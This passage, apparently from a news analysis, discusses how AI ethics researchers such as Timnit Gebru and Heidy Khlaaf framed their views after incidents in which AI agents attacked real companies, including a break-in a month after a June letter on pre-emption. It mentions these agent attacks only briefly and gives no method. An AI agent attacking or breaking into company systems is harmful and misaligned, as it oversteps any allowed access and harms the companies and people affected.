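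The incidents seem to have changed the arguments of prominent AI ethics researchers less than those of politicians. When Timnit Gebru criticized talk of hypothetical autonomous machines on CNN in late 2026, she was repeating her objection to the pause letter. "Hypothetical" was a fair word for such machines in 2023 and still fits extinction, but it no longer fits agents that have attacked real companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and someone who shares her view can treat the break-in as a serious security failure and demand rules to prevent another. These two researchers' views don't determine whether their institutes will work with AI safety groups. AI Now had signed the letter against pre-emption alongside such groups in June, a month before the attack.
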